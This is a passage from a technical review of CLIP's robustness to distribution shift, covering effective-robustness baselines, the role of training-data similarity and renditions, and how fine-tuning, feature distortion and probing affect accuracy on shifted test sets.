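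In an invented example, r₁ = r₂ and θ₂ is 60° from θ₁. Source A points along θ₁, and source B points 20° from θ₁, toward θ₂. Their slopes are cos 60° / cos 0° = 0.50 and cos 40° / cos 20° = 0.82. An equal mixture points 10° from θ₁ and has a slope of cos 50° / cos 10° = 0.65. For models with 80% reference accuracy, the predicted shifted accuracies are about 66% for A, 75% for B and 71% for the mixture.

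A related theorem shows that if an existing model is more robust than one trained on the unfiltered data, filtering the data to favor examples that fit the existing model improves the slope, though not beyond that model's own slope. LAION's makers filtered their data in a similar way, discarding image-text pairs that CLIP scored as poor matches, so models trained on LAION are not entirely independent of OpenAI's CLIP.

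Variety may still make models robust, despite the finding on mixtures. YFCC and LAION each already contain many kinds of image, so combining them adds little variety. Testing the effect of variety requires controlling which kinds of image a dataset contains.

### How the reference test set changes the result

All these experiments use ImageNet as the reference. Shi and colleagues show that this choice affects the comparison, because the ImageNet models were trained on the same distribution as the reference test set and the CLIP models were not.

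One study compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set. When accuracy on ImageNetV2 was plotted against accuracy on ImageNet, the YFCC models were generally above the ImageNet models' line, as in earlier studies. When it was plotted against accuracy on a second reference test set, made from YFCC images, most of the ImageNet models' line was above the YFCC models' line. Each group therefore appeared more robust when the reference came from the other group's training data, even though the models and their accuracy on ImageNetV2 were the same in both plots.

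A model tends to score lower on a reference test set that doesn't match its training data. The baseline trend then predicts lower accuracy under distribution shift, so the model's actual accuracy under shift looks high. Shi and colleagues found the same reversal with small images. ImageNet models look more robust than CIFAR-10 models when CIFAR-10 is the reference, and less robust when ImageNet is.

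### A baseline with two reference tests

They solve this by predicting accuracy under distribution shift from both reference accuracies at once. The procedure for ImageNet and a captioned dataset such as LAION is as follows.

1. Train models on ImageNet, on the captioned dataset and on mixtures of the two, using different amounts of data.
2. Make a labelled test set from the captioned dataset by matching captions with ImageNet class names, and keep these images out of training.
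3. Restrict all the test sets to the classes they share.
4. Measure each model's accuracy x on ImageNet and y on the new test set, and fit this function to the shifted accuracies by least squares on the logit scale:

   β(x, y) = expit( w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b )

5. Calculate effective robustness as ρ = shifted accuracy − β(x, y).

The baseline is now a plane instead of a line. Suppose w_x = w_y = 0.5 and b = −0.4, and two models both score 50% on ImageNet, but one scores 40% on the captioned test set and the other 60%. The plane predicts a shifted accuracy of 35.4% for the first model and 45.1% for the second. A baseline that uses only ImageNet would predict the same shifted accuracy for both, so the whole difference between their shifted accuracies would count as robustness.

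The table shows results for 107 models trained on ImageNet, LAION or mixtures of the two. The values of ρ are averages over the 14 models trained only on LAION.

| Shifted set | R², ImageNet only | R², both tests | ρ of LAION models, ImageNet only | ρ of LAION models, both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | +1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | +9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | +8.71 | −1.10 |
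| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | +4.24 | +1.77 |
| Average | | | +5.96 | −0.00 |

With ImageNet as the only reference test, R² is very low on ImageNet-R because the LAION and ImageNet models follow different trends and a single line fits neither. With both reference tests, one plane fits almost all of the models. The average for YFCC models also falls from 2.59 to 0.77 points.

Shi and colleagues fitted the ImageNet-only line to all 107 models, whereas the usual baseline includes only models trained on the reference data. Their line therefore runs between the two groups. The ImageNet models average 5.05 points below it and the LAION models 5.96 points above it, so the LAION models' advantage is about 11 points. Relative to the fitted plane, both averages are close to zero.

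Least squares makes the errors small for the models used in the fit, so models left out of the fit are a better test. Shi and colleagues downloaded CLIP models that other researchers had trained on LAION. These models' average ρ fell from 22.59 points to 1.30. It fell from 38.92 to −1.31 on ImageNet-Sketch and from 39.80 to 7.49 on ImageNet-R, where about a fifth of the apparent advantage remained. Models trained on YFCC with SLIP, which combines CLIP's training with SimCLR, kept an average of 3.19 points. Shi and colleagues do not treat this as proof of better robustness, because SimCLR's distorted images may change the training distribution.

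### What the second test changes

A LAION model is more accurate on sketches than its ImageNet accuracy alone would predict. The two-test baseline uses its accuracy on both ImageNet and web images, and predicts about the sketch accuracy that the model achieves. By this measure, CLIP's training method gives no additional robustness. However, the web images probably include some drawings and other renditions, so accounting for accuracy on them may remove part of the ability that ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch measure.

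The new baseline doesn't change any model's accuracy on shifted data. On sketches, OpenAI's CLIP is still far more accurate than a ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy. That difference matters to anyone classifying sketches, whatever its cause. The two-test baseline is more useful for deciding whether a new training method is better than an old one or was merely applied to different data.

*Interpreting CLIP* keeps ImageNet as the only reference because it aims to find what robust models have learned that others have not, which requires two groups that clearly differ in robustness. Most zero-shot CLIP models are much more robust than supervised or fine-tuned ones on shifts from ImageNet, but no model stands out with a second reference.

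Shi and colleagues' method requires knowing what data every model was trained on, so it cannot be applied directly to OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data are private. It also needs dozens of extra models for each pair of datasets, and it assumes that the two reference distributions are closer to each other than to the shifted one.

### Removing copies of the test images

If the pretraining data contain the test images, a model may have memorised them. OpenAI checked CLIP's test sets for overlap with the pretraining data and found a median overlap of 2.2%. On a dataset with that much overlap, memorising every copy could raise accuracy by at most 2.2 points, far less than CLIP's advantage on sketches. But a check for copies misses pretraining images that are very similar to test images without being copies.

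In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) measured the similarity of two images as the cosine between their CLIP embeddings. They found that LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's images, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04%. For ImageNet's validation images, the figures were 0.14% in LAION-400M and 2.67% in ImageNet's training set. Each training set thus contained near-duplicates of a larger share of the test set on which its models do comparatively well.

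Accuracy was also closely related to how similar a sketch was to the training images. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no similar training image and up to 69% of those with a duplicate. This doesn't prove that the duplicates helped, since sketches of common objects in a common style may be easier to classify and more frequent on the web.

The researchers tested the cause directly by removing training images similar to the test images and retraining CLIP. They started with a deduplicated LAION of 200 million images and added ImageNet's training images with simple captions. For each test image, they found the closest match in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was closer to the test image than that match. The remaining data were no more similar to the test set than ImageNet's training set is. This removed 8.3 million images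 for ImageNet-Sketch and 5.7 million for ImageNet-R.

| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | 62.12% | 48.61% | 72.63% |
| LAION and ImageNet | 68.66% | 50.21% | 72.90% |
| The same, without images close to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.34% | 44.78% | 69.35% |
| The same, without images close to ImageNet-R | 68.71% | 46.92% | 69.48% |
| The same, without images close to any of six test sets | 68.05% | 44.12% | 67.88% |

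Removing the images closest to ImageNet-Sketch from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on that test set by 5.4 points. An ordinary ImageNet model with 68.34% accuracy on ImageNet would score roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, and the retrained CLIP model still scored about 31 points higher than that. Highly similar images therefore account for only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

The first two rows also help test whether CLIP is robust because it has not trained on ImageNet. Adding ImageNet to the pretraining data raised ImageNet accuracy by 6.5 points, while accuracy on sketches and renditions stayed about the same or rose slightly. ImageNetV2 accuracy rose from 54.2% to 59.7%. This is a smaller gain than Recht and colleagues' line predicts, so effective robustness fell from about 5.4 to 3.7 points. Avoiding ImageNet may contribute to the advantage on ImageNetV2, but a model can train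 on ImageNet and remain far above the baseline on sketches, at least when ImageNet images are a small part of its data. Fine-tuning, which ends with training on those images alone, could have a different effect.

### Removing whole visual styles

The 2023 experiment removed sketches that closely resembled test images but left most others in the training data, so a model could still learn from them how drawings represent objects. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) therefore tried to remove every rendition, meaning drawings, paintings, graphics and other images with simplified textures.

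They labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous and used most of them to train classifiers that sort images by style. Using these classifiers, they estimated that 8% to 14% of the deduplicated LAION dataset consists of renditions, compared with about 1% of ImageNet's training set. After the 2023 experiment's broadest removal, at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or more than 11 million, were renditions.

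The team set the classifiers' thresholds for 98% precision and selected 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions. They also removed images in the wrong style from the test sets, then trained CLIP models on 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training data | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72% | 17.81% |
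| Random sample of LAION | 36.99% | 39.58% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half. The model did slightly better on natural images, so it was not worse in general. Strict filtering had also removed many ambiguous images, such as collages, but adding back only the renditions restored the lost accuracy. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so more natural images would probably not close the gap.

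The model trained on LAION-Natural had about the same average effective robustness (ρ) on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A as models trained on ordinary LAION, but a much lower average ρ on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that CLIP's strong results on renditions come largely from training on renditions. Their experiments do not explain the advantage on shifts between photographs, which must come from something else in LAION's natural images. For example, they did not remove images with unusual viewpoints or backgrounds, and these may help on ObjectNet.

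### What a model can learn from other styles

Even if CLIP needs some renditions, it may not need a sketch of every object. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They used DomainNet, which has images of the same classes in six styles: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and very simple drawings called Quickdraw. They trained CLIP models on datasets of comparable size with different combinations of styles and always tested them on the same classes. The table gives the results for sketches.

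| Training data | Accuracy on sketches of the tested classes |
|---|---|
| Almost only natural images | 19.5% |
| Natural images and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| Natural images and the four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| All of these styles, with sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| All of these styles, with sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| All of these styles, with sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

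Making the training data more varied by adding clip art, paintings and the other styles raised accuracy on sketches by more than 10 points, although the model had not trained on any of the added DomainNet sketches. The model was still about 14 points less accurate than one that had trained on sketches of the tested classes.

Adding sketches of other DomainNet classes made the results slightly worse. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, assuming that any sketch shows one of the classes it saw as sketches in training. To check this, they used sketches of objects that were not possible answers in the test, and accuracy rose to 36.9%. Pretraining images in the required style can therefore be unhelpful if they cover only some of the classes a model must distinguish.

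Variety did not help with every style. Accuracy on Quickdraw remained poor even when the training data included all the other styles. Kempf and colleagues argue that these drawings share too few visual features with other images, so the network processes them separately and cannot apply what it has learned from the other images.

They also trained ordinary classifiers on the same combinations. The classifiers became more robust as the number of styles increased, which supports the view that the data matter most. But the CLIP models were consistently more robust than the classifiers, whereas Fang and colleagues had found no such difference on ImageNet-Captions. Language supervision may therefore add some robustness when the training images are varied, even though it added none on ImageNet's images alone.

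### When the training data are private

Users of OpenAI's CLIP cannot search its training data, remove a style from it or fit Shi and colleagues' plane, but they can test the model on labelled images that could not have been in its pretraining data, such as recent or unpublished ones. This rules out memorised copies as an explanation for its accuracy, but not familiarity with the images' style. Comparing accuracy across the styles, viewpoints or recording devices in the test images can help show which are unfamiliar to the model.

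A public dataset can serve as a rough substitute for the private one. If LAION contains nothing similar to a user's images, a model trained on another broad collection from the web may not have learned from similar images either. Similarity and accuracy were closely related in the 2023 experiment, so the images least similar to anything in LAION deserve the most careful testing.

*Interpreting CLIP* proposes a check that requires neither labels nor training data. In many robust CLIP models, a few components of the image encoder's output are far larger than the rest. The measure for these outlier features is kurtosis. If an image's output vector h has d components with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

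kurtosis = (1/d) · Σᵢ [ (hᵢ − μ) / σ ]⁴

averaged over many images. Normally distributed components give a value of 3, while a vector of 512 components in which one is 1 and the others are 0 has a kurtosis of about 510.

The study covers 16 robust zero-shot CLIP models with five architectures and six pretraining datasets. Most had a kurtosis well above 3. Kurtosis was near 3 in the models trained on ImageNet-Captions and in the supervised ImageNet classifiers, none of which had effective robustness. The number of distinct visual concepts a model represents was a worse indicator of robustness, because it was also high in the models trained on ImageNet-Captions.

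High kurtosis is therefore evidence that a model is robust to the usual shifts from ImageNet, but low kurtosis doesn't show that a model lacks this robustness. Some robust zero-shot models have no outlier features. CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet don't have them either, yet most keep part of their effective robustness. Nobody has shown that the outliers cause robustness, and the study tested only shifts from ImageNet, so a labelled sample from the intended setting is much better evidence for satellite or medical images.

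## What fine-tuning takes away, and why

Training CLIP on labelled ImageNet images makes it much more accurate on ImageNet but less accurate, on average, on shifted data. When Radford and colleagues trained a linear probe on the features of their best model, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%. ImageNetV2 accuracy also rose, by 5.8 points, but the probe lost 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. Average accuracy over these five sets fell from 73.3% to 71.8%.

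End-to-end fine-tuning reduces robustness more than training a probe does. Wortsman and colleagues reran the zero-shot model and the probe, and fine-tuned all the weights starting from the zero-shot classifier.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Linear probe | End-to-end fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5% | 75.8% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 85.3% | 79.8% |
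| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 58.7% | 57.9% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 76.1% | 65.4% |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4% | 72.6% | 68.6% |

A probe leaves the image encoder unchanged, so its 0.8-point loss on shifted data comes entirely from the new weights in the last layer. End-to-end fine-tuning gains one more point on ImageNet but loses another 4 points on shifted data. Most of the total loss therefore probably comes from changes in the encoder, although end-to-end fine-tuning also changes the last layer.

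Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 by 6.3 points, but effective robustness (ρ) fell there too, from +5.8 to −0.1. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* gives the baseline trend for ImageNetV2 as expit(0.9225 · logit(x) − 0.4896), where x is ImageNet accuracy. The trend predicts 64.7% for the zero-shot model and 76.9% for the fine-tuned one.

Some of the advantage remains on drawings and other renditions. The fine-tuned model still scores 5 points higher than EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) on ImageNet-R and 10 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch, although the EfficientNet is more accurate on ImageNet.

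### Small amounts of labelled data

Radford and colleagues also trained probes on 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 labelled images per class, to cover the range between the zero-shot model and the probe trained on all of ImageNet. The probes trained on few images had higher effective robustness than ordinary ImageNet models. This advantage shrank as more labelled images raised ImageNet accuracy, and it was mostly gone with the full training set.

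With 16 labelled images per class, or 16,000 in total, the probe matched the zero-shot model's ImageNet accuracy but was clearly less accurate on shifted data. Both models use the same image features, so the difference must come from the last layer, which the zero-shot model gets from captions and the probe gets from ImageNet photographs.

### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* tests models after every pass through the data, whereas most studies test them only when training has finished. The researchers studied six networks pretrained on ImageNet and Google's BiT models, which are ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k or JFT. They fine-tuned these models on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and measured ρ on CIFAR-10.1, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R.

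In the pretrained models, ρ rose until the middle of fine-tuning and then declined. By the end it had vanished on ImageNetV2 but not on ObjectNet or ImageNet-R. Networks trained from random weights had no significant ρ at any stage. The initial rise probably occurs because a new last layer starts near chance accuracy, where a model can exceed the baseline trend only slightly. A zero-shot CLIP model already has a working last layer, so it starts with a high ρ.

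Both accuracies were still increasing while ρ declined, because shifted accuracy rose more slowly than the baseline trend predicted.

A BiT model can also classify ImageNet images without fine-tuning if its JFT classes are matched to ImageNet's. This model was about 5 points less accurate on ImageNet than zero-shot CLIP but had about the same ρ on ImageNetV2. BiT learned from class labels and has no text encoder, so this result supports the earlier evidence that CLIP's robustness on photographs doesn't depend on language.

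The height of the peak depended on the pretraining data. Models pretrained on larger random samples of JFT reached a higher ρ on CIFAR-10.1, up to a plateau, which may have occurred because every model trained for the same number of steps regardless of dataset size. Pretraining on JFT gave the highest peak, followed by ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet. Training on ImageNet after ImageNet-21k and before CIFAR-10 lowered the peak by about one point. Users who download an already fine-tuned model may therefore have lost some robustness before they start their own fine-tuning.

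The difficulty of the fine-tuning images also mattered. The researchers ranked CIFAR-10's training images by difficulty and fine-tuned on the 5,000 easiest, the 5,000 hardest or 5,000 random ones. The hardest images gave the highest ρ and the easiest the lowest, but both sets gave lower final accuracy than the random one. The hardest images may have given the highest ρ because they are more like those in CIFAR-10.1, or because they are more varied.

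### Images that only robust models classify correctly

Models with high ρ also make different mistakes. The study measures this with dominance probability, the share of images that the less accurate of two models gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. Low dominance probability is one of the conditions that can produce a linear accuracy trend. It is low between ordinary ImageNet models, which suggests that the same images are difficult for all of them. The BiT model at its peak ρ and zero-shot CLIP had higher values. After fine-tuning, the BiT model's values were similar to those of ordinary models, while CLIP's remained somewhat higher even though its ρ was close to zero.

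The ordinary models in the comparison all misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet test images. The BiT model at its peak got about 10% of these right, or 237 images, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. The 237 images came from 198 classes, with at most three in any class, and the researchers saw no pattern in them. They make up only about 0.5% of the test set, so classifying them correctly adds little accuracy. But it is evidence that BiT and CLIP have learned something different from the ordinary models, so combining a robust model with a fine-tuned one is promising.

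### Attempts to keep the advantage

Remembering the pretraining task is not enough to preserve effective robustness (ρ) on CIFAR-10.1, as an experiment with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet shows. Fine-tuning the model to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. When ImageNet images were mixed into the fine-tuning data (a replay buffer), its ImageNet accuracy fell only to 63%, but it retained no more ρ than it did without them.

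They also tried keeping the pretrained last layer. Each CIFAR-10 class corresponds to certain ImageNet classes, so they could fine-tune on CIFAR-10 images with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the possible answers. This made no significant difference to the final ρ, with or without a replay buffer. Varying the difficulty of the images during training didn't preserve a high ρ at high accuracy either.

### Why ImageNet accuracy cannot guide the settings

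Users normally choose the learning rate and the length of training by accuracy on held-out reference images. This can be a poor guide to accuracy under shift. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 for 10 epochs (passes through the data) with learning rates of 3 · 10⁻⁵ and 3 · 10⁻⁶. The two models differed by 0.3 points in ImageNet accuracy but by as much as 8 points in accuracy under shift.

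When a model's accuracy is around 80%, a test set of 50,000 images measures it to within about 0.35 points, while a set of 2,000 images measures it to within about 1.8 points. Comparing two models on the same images is somewhat more precise, but few users could reliably detect a difference of 0.3 points, and detecting it would not show which model did better under shift.

Choosing the model with the highest accuracy on the reference data can also reduce accuracy under distribution shift. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3 · 10⁻⁵ improved ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but reduced accuracy under distribution shift by 8 points. A user tuning for ImageNet accuracy would therefore favor the higher rate.

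The results for BiT and the other pretrained networks seem to conflict with those of Wortsman and colleagues. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* reports that ρ was not sensitive to the learning rate, the loss function or whether training changed the whole network or only the last layer. But those experiments tracked the rise and fall of ρ in models with a new last layer, mainly on close reproductions of the reference test set, while Wortsman and colleagues compared finished CLIP models on an average that includes renditions and sketches. A high learning rate may reduce robustness mostly on the more distant shifts.

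### A two-dimensional example of feature distortion

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, offer an explanation of how fine-tuning can damage good features. A linear example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the correct answer is

y = 1.8x₁ + 1.0x₂

Suppose a pretrained encoder turns the input into a single feature, 0.9x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the last layer (the head) multiplies it by a number v. The pretrained feature is perfect, because v = 2 gives the right answer for every input. But x₂ is zero in every fine-tuning example and takes other values only in the shifted data.

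A linear probe changes only v. Fitting the training examples requires 0.9v = 1.8, so v = 2, which also gives correct answers on the shifted data.

End-to-end fine-tuning also changes the encoder. Let b be the encoder's weight on x₁, which starts at 0.9, and suppose the new head starts at v = 0. Since x₂ is zero in every training example, the encoder's weight on x₂ doesn't affect the training error and stays at 0.5. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps b² − v² at its initial value of 0.81, so b and v grow together. Training ends when b · v reaches 1.8, with b = 1.5 and v = 1.2.

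The fine-tuned model's coefficient for x₁ is still correct, but its coefficient for x₂ is 1.2 · 0.5 = 0.6 instead of 1.0. Fine-tuning fit the head to the enlarged weight on x₁, so the head is now too small for the unchanged weight on x₂. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change "feature distortion".

With more features, the encoder is a matrix B, the head is a vector v, and the squared error for one example is (vᵀBx − y)². The gradient with respect to B is

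2 (vᵀBx − y) · v xᵀ

This gradient is zero in any direction perpendicular to all the training inputs, so fine-tuning doesn't change the features in those directions. In the directions the training data cover, the gradient is proportional to the model's error. A random head makes large errors, so the encoder changes a lot while the head is still learning.

### What the theorem assumes and proves

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for regression with a linear encoder and a linear head. The proof makes the following assumptions.

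- The correct answer is v\*ᵀB\*x, where B\* extracts k useful features from an input with d dimensions. The pretrained encoder B₀ is within a distance ε of B\*, apart from rotation.
- The training examples span fewer than d − k dimensions, and the shifted data vary in every direction.
- Fine-tuning starts from a head v₀ and follows gradient descent with vanishingly small steps.

At every moment of fine-tuning, the average squared error on the shifted data, L, then satisfies

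√L ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

Here w\* = B\*ᵀv\* is the vector of correct weights on the raw input, and σ measures how much the shifted data vary in the direction where they vary least. θ is the largest principal angle between the directions that the pretrained features use and the directions missing from the training data, and cos θ must be above zero. φ² = |(v₀ᵀv\*)² − (v\*ᵀv\*)²| measures the error of the initial head.

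The proof uses the same coupling between head and encoder as the example. The head would have to get close to v\* to be right in the missing directions, where the features don't change. A head that starts far from v\* can only get there if the encoder also changes a lot, which causes errors in the directions that the training data cover. The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early cannot avoid the problem.

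With perfect pretrained features (ε = 0), a linear probe has no shifted error, while fine-tuning from a random head always has some. When the features are imperfect, fine-tuning has the lower reference error because it can correct them.

The bound is too small to explain how much accuracy real models lose. Suppose there are 100 features, cos θ is 0.5, σ and ‖w\*‖ are both 1, and the head starts at zero. The expression in brackets is then 0.0125 − ε. Even with perfect features, the guaranteed squared error is only about 0.00016, while the average squared answer is at least 1. If ε is above 0.0125, there is no guarantee. The theorem shows that distortion can happen, but we need experiments to measure how much it matters.

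### Training the head first

The explanation suggests training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole model from there. In the example, the probe gives v = 2, which already makes the training error zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove that this procedure has no error under distribution shift when the pretrained features are perfect, but their guarantee doesn't cover imperfect features.

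They tested it with CLIP models and with ResNet-50s pretrained by MoCo, a contrastive method that uses unlabeled images. In the table, STL is a dataset with nearly the same classes as CIFAR-10, and the last row is calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Test data | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six reference sets, average | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Ten shifted sets, average | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
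| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| DomainNet, sketches to three other styles | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| FMoW, North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| ImageNet to four shifted sets | 48.1% | 58.1% | 60.6% |

Better reference accuracy doesn't fully explain the improvement. On CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues compared two partly trained models that both had 97.2% reference accuracy. The one that started from a trained head scored 90.2% on STL, while the other scored 81.8%.

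The ImageNet comparison is harder to interpret because fine-tuning after the probe used learning rates about ten times lower than ordinary fine-tuning did. Kumar and colleagues did not find the comparison very sensitive to the learning rate, but given the 8-point difference that Wortsman and colleagues measured, the lower rates are hard to rule out as part of the cause. On the other datasets, Kumar and colleagues chose from six learning rates for both methods.

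Fine-tuning after a probe does not always beat the probe alone under shift. On Living-17, models learn 17 groups of animals from some species and are tested on others, for example on polar bears after training on black bears. With CLIP's ViT-B/16, the probe alone scored 87.6% on the new species, the probe followed by fine-tuning scored 86.1%, and fine-tuning alone scored 81.5%. On the original species, the combination scored 98.0%, slightly better than either method alone.

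### Whether real networks behave this way

Further tests support Kumar and colleagues' explanation. Stopping early did not close fine-tuning's gap with probing, as the theorem predicts for good features and large shifts. Even when they used the shifted test data to choose the learning rate and stopping point, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and probing 67.1%. They also gave the head of a MoCo model ten times the encoder's learning rate, so that it would learn before the features changed much. This raised fine-tuning's accuracy on the new species in Living-17 from 77.7% to 80.4%.

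Features also changed more for reference images than for shifted ones in nine of ten comparisons, as the theory predicts, though the difference was often small. On Living-17, the average feature vector moved by 0.0188 for reference images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. In the linear model, features in the missing directions do not move, but here the features of shifted images moved almost as much as those of reference images. Training the head first had a much larger effect, reducing these distances to 0.0011 and 0.0009.

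Probing lost its advantage when the theory's conditions did not hold. With an older MoCo model whose features were worse, fine-tuning scored 71% on the new species in Living-17, while probing scored 66%. Fine-tuning also did better on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely reproduce the original datasets.

### Starting from a text-built head

The zero-shot classifier gives CLIP a good head before any task training, and Kumar and colleagues suggest using it in place of a linear probe. Wortsman and colleagues started from this head, but end-to-end fine-tuning still reduced average accuracy under distribution shift by 4.8 points.

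The two-dimensional example suggests that starting from a text-built head should help. If v starts at 1.8 instead of 0, fine-tuning ends with v ≈ 1.84 and b ≈ 0.98. The coefficient for x₂ is then 0.92, slightly closer to the correct value of 1.0 than the 0.90 before fine-tuning. In this example, fine-tuning would improve accuracy on both kinds of data.

CLIP's actual loss must therefore involve something the example leaves out. CLIP's pretrained features are imperfect, and a network with many features can fit ImageNet by relying more on patterns that don't help elsewhere. The linear probe's losses on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet show that this can happen without any change in the features. The CIFAR-10 experiment also supports this explanation, since keeping the pretrained last layer, a suitable head, did not preserve ρ.

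A random head seems considerably worse than one built from text. After ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues' ViT-B/16 scored 52.4% on ImageNet-R, even though the coarser ViT-B/32 scores 69.3% without any fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues' larger model, which started from the text-built head, fell only from 89.0% to 79.8%. The models and learning rates also differ, so the head is unlikely to be the only reason for the gap.

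### A study in which full fine-tuning did better

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, report the opposite ranking. They used seven methods to fine-tune a vision transformer on one of DomainNet's six styles, then tested it on the others. Linear probing was the least robust under shift, at 61% ± 5%, and full fine-tuning was the most robust, at 73% ± 2%. The other five methods were nearly as robust as full fine-tuning, though they train only 0.07% to about 2% as many parameters.

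On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, robustness to adversarial examples rose to about 25% early in training, then fell to about 10% by the end. Robustness to images in other styles levelled off and closely followed accuracy on the training style. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness to natural shifts does not trade off with accuracy the way adversarial robustness does.

Their measure makes this conclusion less certain. They don't formally define robustness to other styles, though it appears to mean accuracy on those styles, and they fit no baseline trend. If the probe was also less accurate on the training style, its lower score under shift might be what its reference accuracy predicts. They also report each model's best value during training, which hides any later decline. This alone probably doesn't explain the ranking, since probing stayed ahead in Kumar and colleagues'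 experiments even when fine-tuning could stop at its best point under shift.

The pretraining data are a more likely explanation. Li and colleagues used a model pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which consists mainly of photographs, whereas Kumar and colleagues used CLIP for DomainNet because it had been trained on both photographs and sketches. Kumar and colleagues warned that ImageNet pretraining gives poor features for DomainNet and that probing might not outperform full fine-tuning there. Probing leaves the pretrained features unchanged, so it cannot correct a poor representation of sketches as full fine-tuning can.

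The two DomainNet experiments also differ in size. Kumar and colleagues trained on about 20,000 images from a cleaned version with 40 classes, while Li and colleagues used the full collection of 586,575 images in six styles. Fine-tuning CLIP and the ImageNet-21k model on the same version would separate the effects of pretraining and dataset size. Until then, the 2025 result is a good reason not to assume that freezing the encoder is safer for every pretrained model.

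### When fine-tuning continues past the best point

*Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Onda, Bailey and Farrell, 2026) fine-tuned six models from three families (OpenAI's CLIP, MetaCLIP and DFN) on ImageNet or on photographs of birds, and tested them repeatedly during training. In one test, the models matched images with class names. In another, they matched images with descriptions that left the name out, such as a list of a bird's visible features.

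Fine-tuning sometimes improved how well a model matched descriptions on new datasets before making it worse. By the time the model was best at naming the classes in its own task, its score on other datasets had usually peaked. This happened in 65 of 72 tests on datasets with different classes, and in 40 of 72 on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. In 54 of those 65 tests, the score then fell by more than half a point, and the typical loss was between 1.2 and 1.7 points. The test measures something narrower than ordinary accuracy, but the timing is similar to that of the rise and fall of ρ in the 2021 experiments.

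Models whose weights changed more between the best point and the final choice tended to lose more performance. For matching class names on new datasets, the correlation between weight change and performance drop was 0.73. Weight changes before the best point had no consistent relation to improvement, so the amount of change is not harmful in itself. Longer training could cause both the weight change and the performance drop. Each model was also trained only once in each setting.

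Onda and colleagues closely examined one model fine-tuned on birds and found that it could still separate new bird species using its image embeddings alone. It had become worse at matching images with text, because the wrong descriptions moved closer to the images than the right ones did. This resembles Kumar and colleagues' mismatch between features and head, with the text encoder acting as the head, but another model that Onda and colleagues examined did not show the same change. For models trained in the ordinary way on the bird data, averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones recovered part of the lost ability.

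## Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights

Fine-tuning makes CLIP better on ImageNet but worse on shifted images, so it makes sense to try combining the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. Wortsman and colleagues do this by averaging the two models' weights, in a three-step method they call WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning).

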